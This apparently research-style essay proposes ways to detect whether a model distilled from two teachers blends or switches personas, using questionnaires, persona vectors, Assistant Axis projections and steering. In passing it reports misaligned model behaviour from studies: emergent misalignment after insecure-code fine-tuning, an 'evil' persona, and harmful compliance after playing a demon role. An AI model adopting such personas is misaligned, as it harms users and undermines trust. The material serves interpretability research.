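Costa and Vicente used questionnaires to test whether fine-tuning had damaged a model's ability to play characters, such as a senior guide to Himalayan plants. They mainly used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity on a scale from 0 to 5. They measured robustness, which is how stable the answers are when questions are repeated, and susceptibility, which is how much the characters differ from one another. To calculate susceptibility, they took the standard deviation of the characters' average ratings for each question, then averaged it over all the questions.

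Susceptibility rose by 70% on average across the four models after they were trained on insecure code. The characters differed more from one another mainly because their ratings moved to the ends of the scale. Costa and Vicente measured the whole change in the ratings with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each fine-tuned model's distribution and those of the original models. The divergence averaged 2.03 bits after training on insecure code and 0.57 bits after training on secure code, compared with 0.19 bits between the original models.

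They repeated the test on GPT-4o with a Big Five questionnaire, to check that the effect did not depend on moral questions.

| Change from the original GPT-4o, Big Five questionnaire | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | +1% | +88% |
| Robustness | −57% | −77% |

Two controls suggest that GPT-4o had not simply become less capable. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test did not fall by a statistically detectable amount, and it looked up a number in a table correctly in all 300 attempts. Its open-ended answers also remained coherent, scoring 95.8 out of 100. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3, whose coherence score fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 45.6 after fine-tuning on secure code. Some of the instability in Qwen3's questionnaire answers may come from general damage to the model during fine-tuning.

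Susceptibility can also fail to show that training has damaged a model. Costa and Vicente excluded DeepSeek-V3.1 from their main analysis because both kinds of training disrupted it badly. After training on insecure code, it gave the highest rating in 75% of its answers, but its susceptibility barely changed because characters that mostly give the same rating cannot differ much. A tester should look at the distribution of ratings before interpreting either measure.

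The table shows how a tester could tell this kind of instability from random switching in a distilled student.

| Measurement | Random switching | General loss of coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers to one item | Cluster around A's rating and B's | Spread out, or pile up at the ends of the scale |
| Several items in one message | Match the same teacher | Match neither teacher consistently |
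| Control student with one teacher | Stable | Also unstable, if the training method is the cause |

Comparing whole profiles can help when the ratings of single items are ambiguous. Costa and Vicente used such a comparison to ask whether training on insecure code had just made the models play a nasty character. They had the original versions of three models play eight such characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a corrupt gang enforcer. These characters gave low scores to care and fairness. Without any assigned role, the models trained on insecure code still scored high on both, and most scored higher than before on the other moral foundations. Their profiles did not match those of any of the eight characters.

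A tester can use the same method with the teachers in place of the nasty characters. If the student's profile after one kind of conversation is flat and resembles neither teacher A's nor teacher B's, switching between the two is a poor explanation for the student's answers, however much they vary.

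## Measuring persona directions inside the model

Tests based on writing style, names and value questionnaires all examine the text a student writes. A tester who has the student's weights can also examine its activations as it writes, and check whether they shift between patterns associated with two teachers. The tester needs only answers from the teachers, so this works even if the teachers are closed commercial models.

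### Activations and directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer, it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If warm answers tend to put the point in one area and curt answers in another, the direction from the curt area to the warm area represents warmth.

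The simplest way to find such a direction is to average the activations under each condition and subtract one average from the other. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 3) for warm answers and (2, −1) for curt ones. The difference is (3, 4), with a length of 5. The tester can then calculate a new answer's projection, or its position along this direction, by multiplying the matching numbers, adding the products and dividing by the length. For an answer with activation (4, 2), this gives (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 4. The warm average projects to 5.4 and the curt average to 0.4, so the new answer is nearer the warm end.

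### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) largely automated this subtraction in *Persona Vectors*. As Lambert describes it, the tester starts with a trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it, and the model under study answers questions under both.

Some answers don't show what their prompt asked for, so a judge model filters them. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 20 questions with five phrasings of each instruction, and kept only answers that passed a threshold for both the trait and coherence. The tester averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, then over the answers in each group, and subtracts:

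**v** = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

This is the persona vector. It differs from layer to layer, and Chen and colleagues kept the layer where it had the strongest effect on behaviour. They measured that effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it writes:

**h** ← **h** + α**v**.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The projection of the model's activation onto the vector at the last token of the prompt also predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait.

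Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to study fine-tuning. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced, and that steering could control these shifts. A related measure, used before training, compares the activations for a training answer with those for the model's own answer along the persona vector. An answer with a large difference is likely to shift the model's character. A developer could score each teacher's answers this way before distillation to see whether they would shift the student's character in different directions.

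The experiments used narrow fine-tuning, so they don't show what happens when a student learns from two teachers with conflicting traits. Shifts along different trait vectors also tended to occur together, so a shift along one vector may come from a change in another trait. Beckmann and Butlin point out that simple fine-tuning can act like adding one fixed vector at every token. A student changed only in this way would shift in the same direction in every context, so a student that switches personas by context must have learned a shift that depends on the prompt.

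### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, applies a similar method to whole characters. The researchers wrote prompts for 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play them. Each role had five system prompts, and the models answered the same 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 answers per role. After a judge model removed answers that didn't show the role, the researchers averaged the activations of the rest.

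They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance among the roles. The first component had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and analysts and reviewers at the other, and the models' ordinary assistant character was close to the analysts and reviewers. To measure this difference directly, the researchers calculated the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average of the fully played roles from the average of the model's ordinary answers.

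Three frontier models played users in a test of what moves a model along the axis. The test covered four subjects, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each. The tested models stayed close to their usual position in conversations about code and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. Requests for practical instructions and technical explanations kept a model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that it reflect on itself and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis.

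This is a serious confound when the student learned programming and advice from different teachers. A model with only one teacher would probably also move along the Assistant Axis between a conversation about code and one about bereavement. The tester therefore needs to find a direction that separates these particular teachers, and to take the same measurements on the student before distillation.

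A projection can also miss a difference. On 18,777 answers from ordinary chats, the components from the role-playing experiment explained only 19.4–33.6% of the variance in activations. The researchers think the rest probably reflects content and syntax, but it could include habits, such as a favourite example name, that distinguish two teachers without making either resemble a bard or an analyst. A student whose position on the axis is the same in every context may still be switching between its teachers' habits in ways the components don't capture.

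### A direction between two teachers

The direction proposed here extends these methods to a student of two teachers. The closest published work is *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which studies a single prompted teacher. The researchers measured how a trait prompt shifted the teacher's activations, then how training on the teacher's answers shifted the student's. They compared the two shifts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

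With two teachers, the tester gives both the same prompts and runs their answers through the student. For each answer, the student's activations are averaged over the answer's tokens at one layer. If **μ**_A and **μ**_B are the averages over all of A's and B's answers, the teacher-contrast direction is

**v** = **μ**_A − **μ**_B.

The student then answers new prompts itself. For a convenient scale, let **m** be the midpoint between the teachers' averages and score an answer with activation **h** as

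*t* = 2(**h** − **m**) · **v** / ‖**v**‖².

A's average has a score of +1 and B's has a score of −1. The subject of a prompt can shift every answer to it, so the tester should calculate **m** separately for each new prompt, using fresh answers from both teachers.

The teachers' answers have to go in the model's turn. Beckmann and Butlin found that while Qwen 3 32B processed a user's messages, its position on the Assistant Axis was nearly the same whether or not they held its own replies at the assistant end of the axis. They suggest that the axis represents the user during those messages. The comparison is fair in the model's own turn because a model computes essentially the same activations when it reads an answer there as when it writes it.

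A tester should judge a direction by answers to new prompts, never by the answers used to build it, because a difference of averages can separate those answers by chance. Suppose activations had 5,000 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the tester used 100 answers from each of two identical teachers. The difference between the averages would have a variance of 0.02 in each dimension, so its expected squared length would be 5,000 × 0.02 = 100. The two sets of answers would be about ten standard deviations apart along this direction, but the gap would disappear on new answers. Real dimensions are correlated, which makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it.

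### One cluster, two clusters or clusters that follow the context

The table gives invented scores for three students, each with four answers per context.

| Student | Mathematics | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Blending | −0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.1, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 |
| Random switching | −1.1, −0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | −1.0, −0.9, 0.8, 1.1 |
| Context-triggered switching | 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | −1.2, −1.0, −0.9, −0.9 |

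All three students' scores average 0 over their eight answers. The blending student's scores form one cluster around 0. The second student's form two clusters in each context. The third student's form one cluster near A in mathematics and another near B in advice. With more answers, the earlier tests for two groups apply to these scores as they do to ratings of warmth.

Real clusters will rarely fall exactly at +1 and −1, so the tester again needs the single-teacher students' averages to know where to expect them. If the A-only student averages 0.6 and the B-only student −0.6, then clusters at 0.6 and −0.6 are as far apart as full switching could make them.

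Scores from the end of the prompt can help distinguish random switching from context-triggered switching. Activations at that point depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for every sample apart from tiny rounding differences. A student that switches at random therefore has the same score there whether its answer goes on to resemble A or B, and the scores can separate only after it has picked different words. With context-triggered switching, the scores may already differ between a mathematics prompt and a request for advice. The user's manner could also cause such a difference, so the tester should compare it with the difference for the same prompts in the student before distillation.

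### Following an answer token by token

Averaging the score over an answer hides how it changes within the answer. If a student writes 200 tokens with a score of 1 and then 200 with a score of −1, the average is 0, the same as for an answer that stays midway between the teachers throughout. A plot of the score at each token would show the change.

Such a plot might also show a student settling on a teacher. In the earlier example of the mixture formula, A's probability rose from 50% to 86% after 10 tokens and 97% after 20. If the score followed this probability, it would rise from 0 to 0.72 and then 0.95. Its average over a 400-token answer would be about 0.98, which would hide the fact that both teachers were equally likely at the start. Averaging across answers can also hide the change, because if half the answers rise towards A and half fall towards B, the average score at every position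 is 0.

Nobody has shown that a student's activations follow the probability of each teacher so neatly. Activations fluctuate from token to token, and a comma or a digit may have a characteristic score no matter who wrote the text. The tester can smooth the scores over about 20 tokens and compare the plot with plots for the two single-teacher students. A sharp change when an answer reaches a formula means little if the student trained only on teacher A shows the same change.

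A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests why a student might keep one teacher's persona after settling into it. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but moved the stored activations for the model's earlier replies about 15% towards the assistant end. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten samples, while the edited model called itself a language model in all ten. The model's persona therefore depended partly on the stored activations, not only on the text. Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary. A tester could similarly move the stored activations for the first 20 tokens of a student's answer from A towards B, then check whether the rest of the answer also shifts towards B.

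### Topic and formatting

Inferring switching from the scores assumes, first, that the direction captures differences between the teachers rather than between the topics they wrote about. Using the same prompts for both teachers, as with the attribution classifiers, removes much of the difference in topic. If the judge rejects one teacher's answer, the tester should also drop the other teacher's answer to that prompt so that the sets still match.

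Matched prompts don't remove differences in layout. If teacher A writes bulleted lists and teacher B writes paragraphs, the direction may mostly detect bullets. To check this, the tester can have an unrelated model rewrite both teachers' answers in one layout and see whether the direction still separates them. The tester can also score A's answers on mathematics and on advice against one fixed midpoint. If those two sets of answers differ as much as A's and B's do, the direction is measuring the topic.

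*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of traits passed down a line of models, includes controls that testers could copy. To test a direction that contrasted owls with dolphins, the researchers compared it with a random direction and with a decoy, which they built by subtracting one dolphin direction from another made from different prompts. With two teachers, testers could build the decoy from the difference between two halves of teacher A's answers, each half answering different prompts. If the student's scores form clusters along the decoy, the prompts caused those clusters.

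The tester can use control students to avoid comparing different texts. Running the same text through the A-only and B-only students and subtracting their activations keeps topic and layout constant, so any difference comes from what the students learned. That difference may still reflect the layouts they learned to predict, and the activations are comparable only if all the students started from the same weights. The tester can then run the same text through the two-teacher student. If its activations are closer to the A-only student's on mathematics prompts and closer to the B-only student's on requests for advice, training has shifted them in a way that depends on the context.

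A direction can work well and still depend on the examples used to extract it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil from three kinds of text: descriptions of a character, dialogues and stories. Any two of the vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet each vector made the model's answers more evil in all three formats. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so these vectors clearly overlap but are far from identical. Using a different judge model changed the vectors much less; those for the same trait had similarities of at least 0.93. A teacher-contrast direction built from mathematics may likewise differ from one built from advice. The tester should build both and check whether each separates the teachers' answers in the other context.

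### Differences off the line

Two very different characters can have the same projection onto a persona direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but models that had just played the demon were more willing to help with harmful requests. The teacher-contrast direction separates teacher A from teacher B by construction, but it can't show whether an answer resembles a third character.

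Suppose A is at (1, 0), B at (−1, 0) and the student at (0, 3). The student's score is 0, the same as for a blend, although it is farther from both teachers than they are from each other. To detect this, the tester measures how far each answer lies from the line between the teachers. An answer's content also moves it off this line, so the tester should compare the student's distance with those of the teachers' answers to the same prompt. A student whose distance is well outside the teachers' range may have returned to earlier habits or lost coherence.

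A tester could learn more by measuring separate directions for warmth, caution and formality alongside the teacher contrast. They should check how much these directions overlap, since two that nearly coincide count as one piece of evidence. In *PERSONA* (2026), according to Lambert, vectors for opposite traits pointed in strongly opposed directions, with a similarity of −0.843 between outgoing and solitary. Some vectors for traits from different categories were also correlated.

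Failing to find a direction is weak evidence that none exists. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model can recover a direction that the standard procedure fails to extract. If the tester finds no direction for B's character in the two-teacher student, they could try one taken from the B-only student before concluding that the character is absent. *The Assistant Axis* also says that the assumption of a linear direction for the assistant is probably flawed, and that some of the character may be in the weights without appearing in the activations.

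### Steering as a causal check

A direction may indicate which teacher an answer resembles without contributing to that resemblance. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examines this gap between reading a direction and steering with it, and measures reading with a simple classifier trained on the activations. A perfect score means that a flat boundary completely separates the activations from the two conditions, but the difference between them may still not affect what the model writes.

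Steering tests whether the teacher-contrast direction has a causal role in the student's behavior. The tester adds the direction while the student answers neutral prompts, subtracts it in another set of runs, and counts how often each teacher's habits appear. As before, teacher A uses the name Alex in examples and teacher B uses Sam. If the direction has a causal role, adding it should make Alex more common, and subtracting it should make Sam more common. Adding a random direction or the decoy at the same strength should not make either name more common.

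The tester should build the direction from answers that contain no example names. Otherwise the direction might simply contain the word "Alex", which would make the result trivial. If a direction built without names still changes the names, the student has learned to connect them with A's other habits. This would be better evidence for a shared character than a change in the habits used to build the direction.

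The effect of steering also depends on the strength and layer of the intervention. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at the chosen layer, so that settings are comparable across models. Steering too strongly damages the writing. In one of their tests, steered answers averaged 56 to 72 out of 100 for coherence, depending on the vector. According to Beckmann and Butlin, steering usually works in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones. Failure at one layer is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a direction.

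Steering along the Assistant Axis changed what models said about themselves. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but when the researchers steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. This shows that a direction can affect identity claims, but not that the same change would happen without steering.

Blocking the movement is a more direct test of an observed switch. The researchers behind *The Assistant Axis* set a minimum position on the axis and moved the activations back whenever they fell below it. On prompts that used an assigned character to elicit harmful answers, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. They had to apply it at several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. For a student that becomes like A when a request for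 advice contains code, the tester would hold its activations at the score it has for advice without code:

**h** ← **h** − (**h** · **u** − *c*)**u**,

where **u** is the teacher-contrast direction scaled to a length of 1, and *c* is the usual projection for advice without code. The table shows how to read the two tests together.

| Adding the direction | Blocking movement along it | Likely reading |
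|---|---|---|
| A's habits increase | The switch disappears | The direction helps to produce the switch |
| A's habits increase | The switch remains | The student can switch by another route |
| No change | The switch remains | The direction can be read but has no clear role |

The result in the second row may be common. If two or three directions encode the difference between the teachers, blocking one leaves the others in place. The tester can then block several together and compare the result with blocking the same number of random directions.

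### Directions that existed before distillation

A direction that separates the teachers inside a student may have existed before distillation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The traits developed at different rates, and humour was still barely present in the base model when pretraining ended. The earliest vectors had a similarity of about 0.3 to the final ones, but they could still steer the finished assistant. The results largely held for a second model, Apertus-8B, though its earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

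A base model probably has directions for curtness and warmth before it learns from a curt or warm teacher, and distillation may only change where the student sits along them. Finding such a direction in the student is therefore not evidence that the two teachers created it. The tester should use the student's activations from before distillation to compute a direction that separates teacher A's answers from teacher B's, then project activations from the student's own answers before and after distillation onto it. If the student already shifted towards A on mathematics and B on advice by the same amount before distillation, distillation did not add to that shift.

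The finding may not extend to whole teachers. Evil and impoliteness are common in web text, so representing them early helps a model predict that text. But a student may have no direction for a teacher that rounds numbers in an unusual way and often uses the name Alex until it trains on that teacher's answers. Tracking the teacher contrast through distillation would show whether the student uses an existing direction or forms a new one.

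### Positions on a scale or separate characters

If a student's scores form two clusters and steering moves it between them, the clusters may still be two states of one character, much as a person can have two common moods. Beckmann and Butlin discuss this problem in asking which parts of a language model, if any, might count as separate minds. They propose that a persona corresponds to a region of activation space where the model's activations tend to end up. The activations are also hard to move out of the region, and while they are there the model has a broad and coherent set of behaviours across unrelated contexts. On this account, the model changes to another character when its activations cross the region's boundary, and small movements within the region are variations of the same character.

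They see partial evidence for three such regions: the helpful assistant, an "evil" persona, and one that claims to be conscious. Part of the evidence for the evil persona is that fine-tuning on quite different data, bad medical advice and extreme sports, shifted models in highly correlated directions. They consider roles shallower than personas, because a model can play Charles Darwin convincingly while its internal representations of what is true stay largely the same.

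By this standard, two commercial assistants would probably fall in the same region. Both are helpful, mostly honest and reluctant to cause harm, so a student that alternates between their manners may have one persona with two styles. This standard is stricter than the definition used for the other tests, which counts tone and self-description as parts of a persona. Teachers that make opposite choices about harm to people are more likely to fall in separate regions.

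It is also unclear whether models resist leaving a region. The latest user message explained more than half the variation in position on the Assistant Axis, which suggests models move along it fairly easily. But users' messages depend on what the model has just said, so some of that apparent influence could come from the model's earlier position.

A tester could look for a boundary between A and B by pushing the student from A towards B for the first 20 tokens of an answer, then stopping. If the positions form a continuous scale, doubling the push should move the rest of the answer roughly twice as far. If there are two regions, the effect of small pushes should fade, while larger ones should move the student all the way to B. The words written during the push could produce the same pattern, because an answer that starts in B's manner tends to continue in it. The tester can check for this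 by giving the same 20 tokens to an unpushed copy of the student. If the copy continues in the same way, the words are enough to explain the change.

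## Combining the tests in one experiment

A student model can have two clusters in its activations, give the wrong name for itself or show an unsteady value profile for reasons other than having two teachers. Running several tests on one student whose teachers are known would rule out some of those reasons. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

Studies of students with several teachers mostly measure skills. Kim (2026), in *Compete Then Collaborate*, had four frontier models teach one student to program. *Janus-MOPD* (2026) tracks the student's internal changes during multi-teacher distillation, but only for abilities. Jang and colleagues' work on Dream-7B covered two known teachers but used only one test, attribution. The LessWrong post *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* combined tests of identity, political answers, honesty and style, but on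 models whose teachers are undisclosed.

In the closest experiment, *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), Zhang, Jing and colleagues fine-tuned teachers for skills such as programming, had them choose between ordinary words in unrelated prompts, and trained students on the choices. A student trained on a mixture of two teachers' choices kept contributions from both. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences, using a single teacher instructed to love two colours. Its student did not always pick up both preferences. The average gap between them was 3.05 nats for colours classed as aligned and 5.38 for colours classed as opposed. Where A's and B's habits conflict, one teacher may therefore dominate, and the dominant teacher may differ from habit to habit.

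### The students to train

The missing experiment proposed here needs two teachers that differ in everything the tester wants to measure: style, a few arbitrary habits, values and name. Models from one family are a risky choice because they can be hard to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), the best classifier distinguished Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4 92.3% of the time, but distinguished two Qwen models of different sizes only 62.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 would be a reasonable pair, with OLMo-3-32B base as the student, because OLMo picked up each one's name from ordinary answers in the LessWrong experiment *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*. The tester would still need to check that the two teachers' value profiles differ.

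Half the prompts are about mathematics and half are requests for advice, and both teachers answer all of them. The tester then trains seven kinds of student from the same starting weights, with the same prompts and settings.

| Student | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A's answers to all prompts | Shows A's character as this student can copy it |
| B only | B's answers to all prompts | Shows the same for B |
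| Human | Human-written answers to all prompts | Shows what fine-tuning changes without either teacher |
| Random mixture | A's or B's answer, by chance | Shows the effect of two teachers without a link to subject |
| Subject mixture | A on mathematics, B on advice | Shows whether that link causes switching |
| Known switcher | Random mixture, with a tag in the prompt for each teacher | Checks that the tests can detect a switch |
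| Averaged student | Average of the two teachers' token probabilities | Checks that the tests can recognise a blend |

*Train4Merge* (2026) uses part of this design for skills, training single-teacher and multi-teacher students from the same starting model. The tester also runs every test on the model before this training.

The main comparison is between the subject mixture and the random mixture, because they differ only in which prompts each teacher's answers are paired with. Suppose the subject mixture resembles teacher A in 75% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its advice, a gap of 45 points, while the random mixture resembles A in 55% and 48%, a gap of 7 points. Pairing teachers with subjects then accounts for the other 38 points of the subject mixture's gap. If the answers of the known switcher, a student built to switch, differ by 76 points between its two tags, the subject mixture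 switches about half as strongly.

In half of the training runs for the subject mixture, the tester should swap the teachers so that B supervises mathematics and A supervises advice. This should reverse a gap that comes from the teachers but not one that comes from the subjects.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that a teacher affects a student's abilities far outside the field of its training prompts, so sending each prompt to the teacher for its field doesn't confine that teacher's influence to that field. If the same is true of character, the subject mixture may be closer to a blend of its teachers than to a model that switches cleanly between them by subject.

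To keep the comparison fair, the tester should shuffle the two teachers' answers together, because *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) found that training on incompatible teachers one after another can overwrite what the student learned earlier. Each token in a long answer should also get less weight, or A's long mathematical answers will outweigh B's advice. The A-only student is trained on twice as many of A's answers as the students trained on mixtures, so the tester should also test a copy of it saved halfway through training.

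*Distill What You Trust* (2026) notes that when a prompt combines two subjects, the subjects alone don't determine which teacher should supervise the answer. In one of its training sets, 72% of the prompts were of this kind. In this experiment, the tester can leave such prompts out of training and keep them for testing, where a question like the one about funeral costs is especially useful.

### Building a known switcher and a known blend

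The known switcher's prompts begin with a meaningless code, such as K7 when the answer comes from A and R2 when it comes from B. If a test can't distinguish the switcher's K7 answers from its R2 answers, then finding no switch in the subject mixture with that test is only weak evidence that there is none.

The opposite error is also possible, since a tag that always predicts the teacher may create a switch unusually easy to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models with deliberately planted habits and found that interpretability methods' success depends strongly on how researchers trained the models. The tester should therefore train weaker switchers too, such as one whose tag matches the teacher only 75% of the time, and report the weakest switch that each test detects. The same study kept only students that showed the planted habit about as often as their teachers did, but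 in under 1.5% of control answers. A known switcher should pass a similar check before the tester relies on it.

The averaged student is hard to train directly from the teachers, because companies rarely release the full token probabilities of closed models, and two companies' models usually divide text into different tokens. The tester can instead average the probabilities of the A-only and B-only students and train the new student to match the result. This works because those two students share a vocabulary and the tester has their weights.

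The training method can affect whether a student picks up a teacher's style. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tested whether students adopt a teacher's habit of reasoning in Spanish. They did in most set-ups, but not when they trained on text they had written themselves, using the divergence with the student's probabilities first. To avoid this, the tester can train on text written by the two teachers and put the averaged probabilities first.

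Even then, the blend is only approximate. Once an answer has opened with B's sympathy, the A-only student may also assign high probability to a sympathetic continuation, so the averaged student can drift into one teacher's manner. There would also be little to blend if the teachers were as similar as those Gao and colleagues compared. The tester should confirm that the averaged student's answers fall between A's and B's before using it as a standard.

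### Why a common rewriter may not help

If one model rewrites all the answers to remove the teachers' styles, the remaining differences between students may not come only from values or judgement. Rewriting can leave traces of the original writers, as the "caveman" rewrite did for DeepSeek-V3.1. A rewrite normally keeps an answer's points, recommendations and omissions, which can identify a teacher. Removing only visible format markers is even less effective. After deleting GPT-OSS's channel labels and Qwen's thinking tags, Jang and colleagues still found syntax typical of each teacher in their students' answers.

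The rewriter may also add traits of its own. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded unfaithful paraphrases and any that contained telltale words. They then trained one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining paraphrases and another on paraphrases the same model wrote without the instruction. The first copy named dolphins as its favourite 19.1 percentage points more often than the second. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the effect was still 18.1 points.

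The effect was strong for only two of the five animals. The rewriter and student were also the same model, so the effect may be weaker with an unrelated rewriter. Still, it means the common rewriter could act as a third teacher. Its traits would affect the A-only and B-only students about equally and largely cancel out when the tester compares those students. They would not cancel in a comparison with the human-written answers, unless the rewriter had rewritten those too.

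Rewriting the teachers' answers is still useful as an extra condition. If the A-only and B-only students remain different after training on rewritten answers, the difference doesn't depend on the original wording. If they become alike, the tester can't tell whether the difference came from style or whether the rewriter also removed differences in the advice. Even if a classifier can no longer recognise A's answers, traces of A may remain, since Gisler and colleagues found no wording that explained the transfer.

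### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives the expected results for a two-teacher student, with mathematics and advice as the contexts.

| Hypothesis | Attribution | Context probes | Identity questions | Questionnaires | Internal projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | Scores between the teachers' | No shift towards either teacher | Similar mix of names in both contexts | One profile between A's and B's | One cluster between the teachers |
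| Random switching | Two groups in each context | Repeats of one prompt differ as much as different contexts | A's or B's name, matching other habits in the same message | Answers in one message fit one teacher | Two clusters in each context |
| Context-triggered switching | Near A in mathematics, near B in advice | Unrelated habits change together | Name may follow the context | Profile follows the context | Cluster follows the context |
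| Adaptation | No added shift towards either teacher | Only what the situation explains changes | Same name | Similar ranking of values | Shifts about as large as in single-teacher students |
| Dominance by A | Near the A-only student | Same as the A-only student | Same as the A-only student | A's profile | One cluster near A |
| Return to earlier habits | Near the student before distillation | Same as before distillation | Name from before distillation | Earlier profile | Position from before distillation |

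The identity column deserves the least weight, because later training can set the name a student states, and some teachers' names rarely carry over to their students. Adaptation can also occur alongside blending or dominance. For example, a student that mostly resembles teacher A may still be gentler with bereaved users.

The LessWrong post *Personascope measuring how deeply LLMs adopt personas* is a precedent for this kind of battery. It runs the same 30 items on every combination of model and assigned character, and scores identity separately from behaviour. Separate scores matter even more with two teachers, because a total score would not show that a student had teacher A's name but teacher B's values.

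### When the tests disagree

Suppose the subject mixture always gives the same name, but its value profile is close to A's after mathematics and to B's after a request for advice. The constant name is weak evidence against switching. The shift in values is stronger evidence for switching if the profiles move towards the teachers' profiles and not just away from each other, the random mixture doesn't show the same shift, and the student's choices in realistic dilemmas shift too. If all three conditions hold, the tester should report that the student has one identity claim and two value profiles. If only the questionnaire scores shift, the student may describe itself differently in the two contexts but still give the same advice.

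The second conflict arises when a student seems equally warm everywhere and gives the same name and values, but the projections of its activations form one cluster for mathematics and another for advice. The tester should first look for the same clusters in the A-only student and in the student before distillation. If they appear there too, they probably reflect the topic.

If only the subject mixture shows these internal differences, the tests of its answers may be too coarse to detect their effects. In their main programming experiment, Zhang, Jing and colleagues detected an internal change toward the teacher before the student's programming scores had improved significantly. A finer test could adapt their method. They used prompts on which the shared starting model gave two ordinary words almost equal probability, within 2 percentage points of 50%, so a slight change in preference could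 flip the choice. A tester could collect such choices, keep those on which the A-only and B-only students differ, and give them to the two-teacher student after mathematics and after advice.

The tester can then use steering to check whether the internal difference affects the answers. If neither steering nor the finely balanced choices reveal an effect, the student has behaved as one character in every context tested. The clusters are still a reason to test more contexts, particularly ones closer to a single teacher's training prompts.

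### How many answers are enough

The experiment on learned names asked 22 identity questions eight times each, which gives 176 answers. Treating them as independent would overstate the precision, because answers to the same question tend to agree. If a model gives *m* answers to each question and any two of them correlate at ρ, then *n* answers carry about as much information as

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

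independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 176 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 39. For a name that appears in half the answers, the standard error is √(0.25/176), or 3.8 percentage points, if the tester ignores the correlation, and 8.0 points if they take it into account. The 95% margin grows from about 7 points to 16. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, so the tester should estimate it from the data.

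Sampling each question more often barely helps. Even with unlimited samples of the same 22 questions, the effective number could not exceed 22/0.5, or 44. Asking 88 questions twice each also gives 176 answers, but the effective number is 117 and the standard error is 4.6 points.

Gisler and colleagues handled this well by asking 50 questions 200 times each, calculating a rate for every question, and basing the standard error on the spread of those 50 rates rather than on the 10,000 answers. They also compared students question by question, which removes the differences between easy and leading questions that affect both students alike.

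### Repeating the training

Asking more questions measures one trained student more precisely, but another training run on the same data could produce a different student. Dubiński and colleagues trained three to six models for each mixture of data. The experiment on learned names had only one run per condition.

Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two kinds of student is then about 23 points with three runs of each, and about 13 with six. The 38-point gap in the earlier example would be clear with three runs, but a 15-point gap would need six or more.

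Changing only the random seed is not enough, because every run then uses the same teacher answers and the same random assignment of teachers to prompts. In their programming experiment, Zhang, Jing and colleagues built five separate data sets, each with a newly trained teacher, and trained three students and matched controls on each. The real data gave better results than the control in all 15 comparisons, by 4.8 points on average. In a two-teacher experiment, the tester should likewise sample new answers from A and B and randomly reassign the teachers to prompts.

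Seven kinds of student with six runs each make 42 training runs, which is realistic because the study in which teachers imitated each other needed 36.

### Many comparisons and contexts chosen in advance

Five tests in four contexts, each compared with two teachers, give 40 comparisons. If the student doesn't switch at all and the comparisons are independent, there is still an 87% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each would need a *p*-value below 0.00125. Rawat and colleagues use this correction for the number of rival teachers, and they also require two separate sets of prompts to point to the same teacher.

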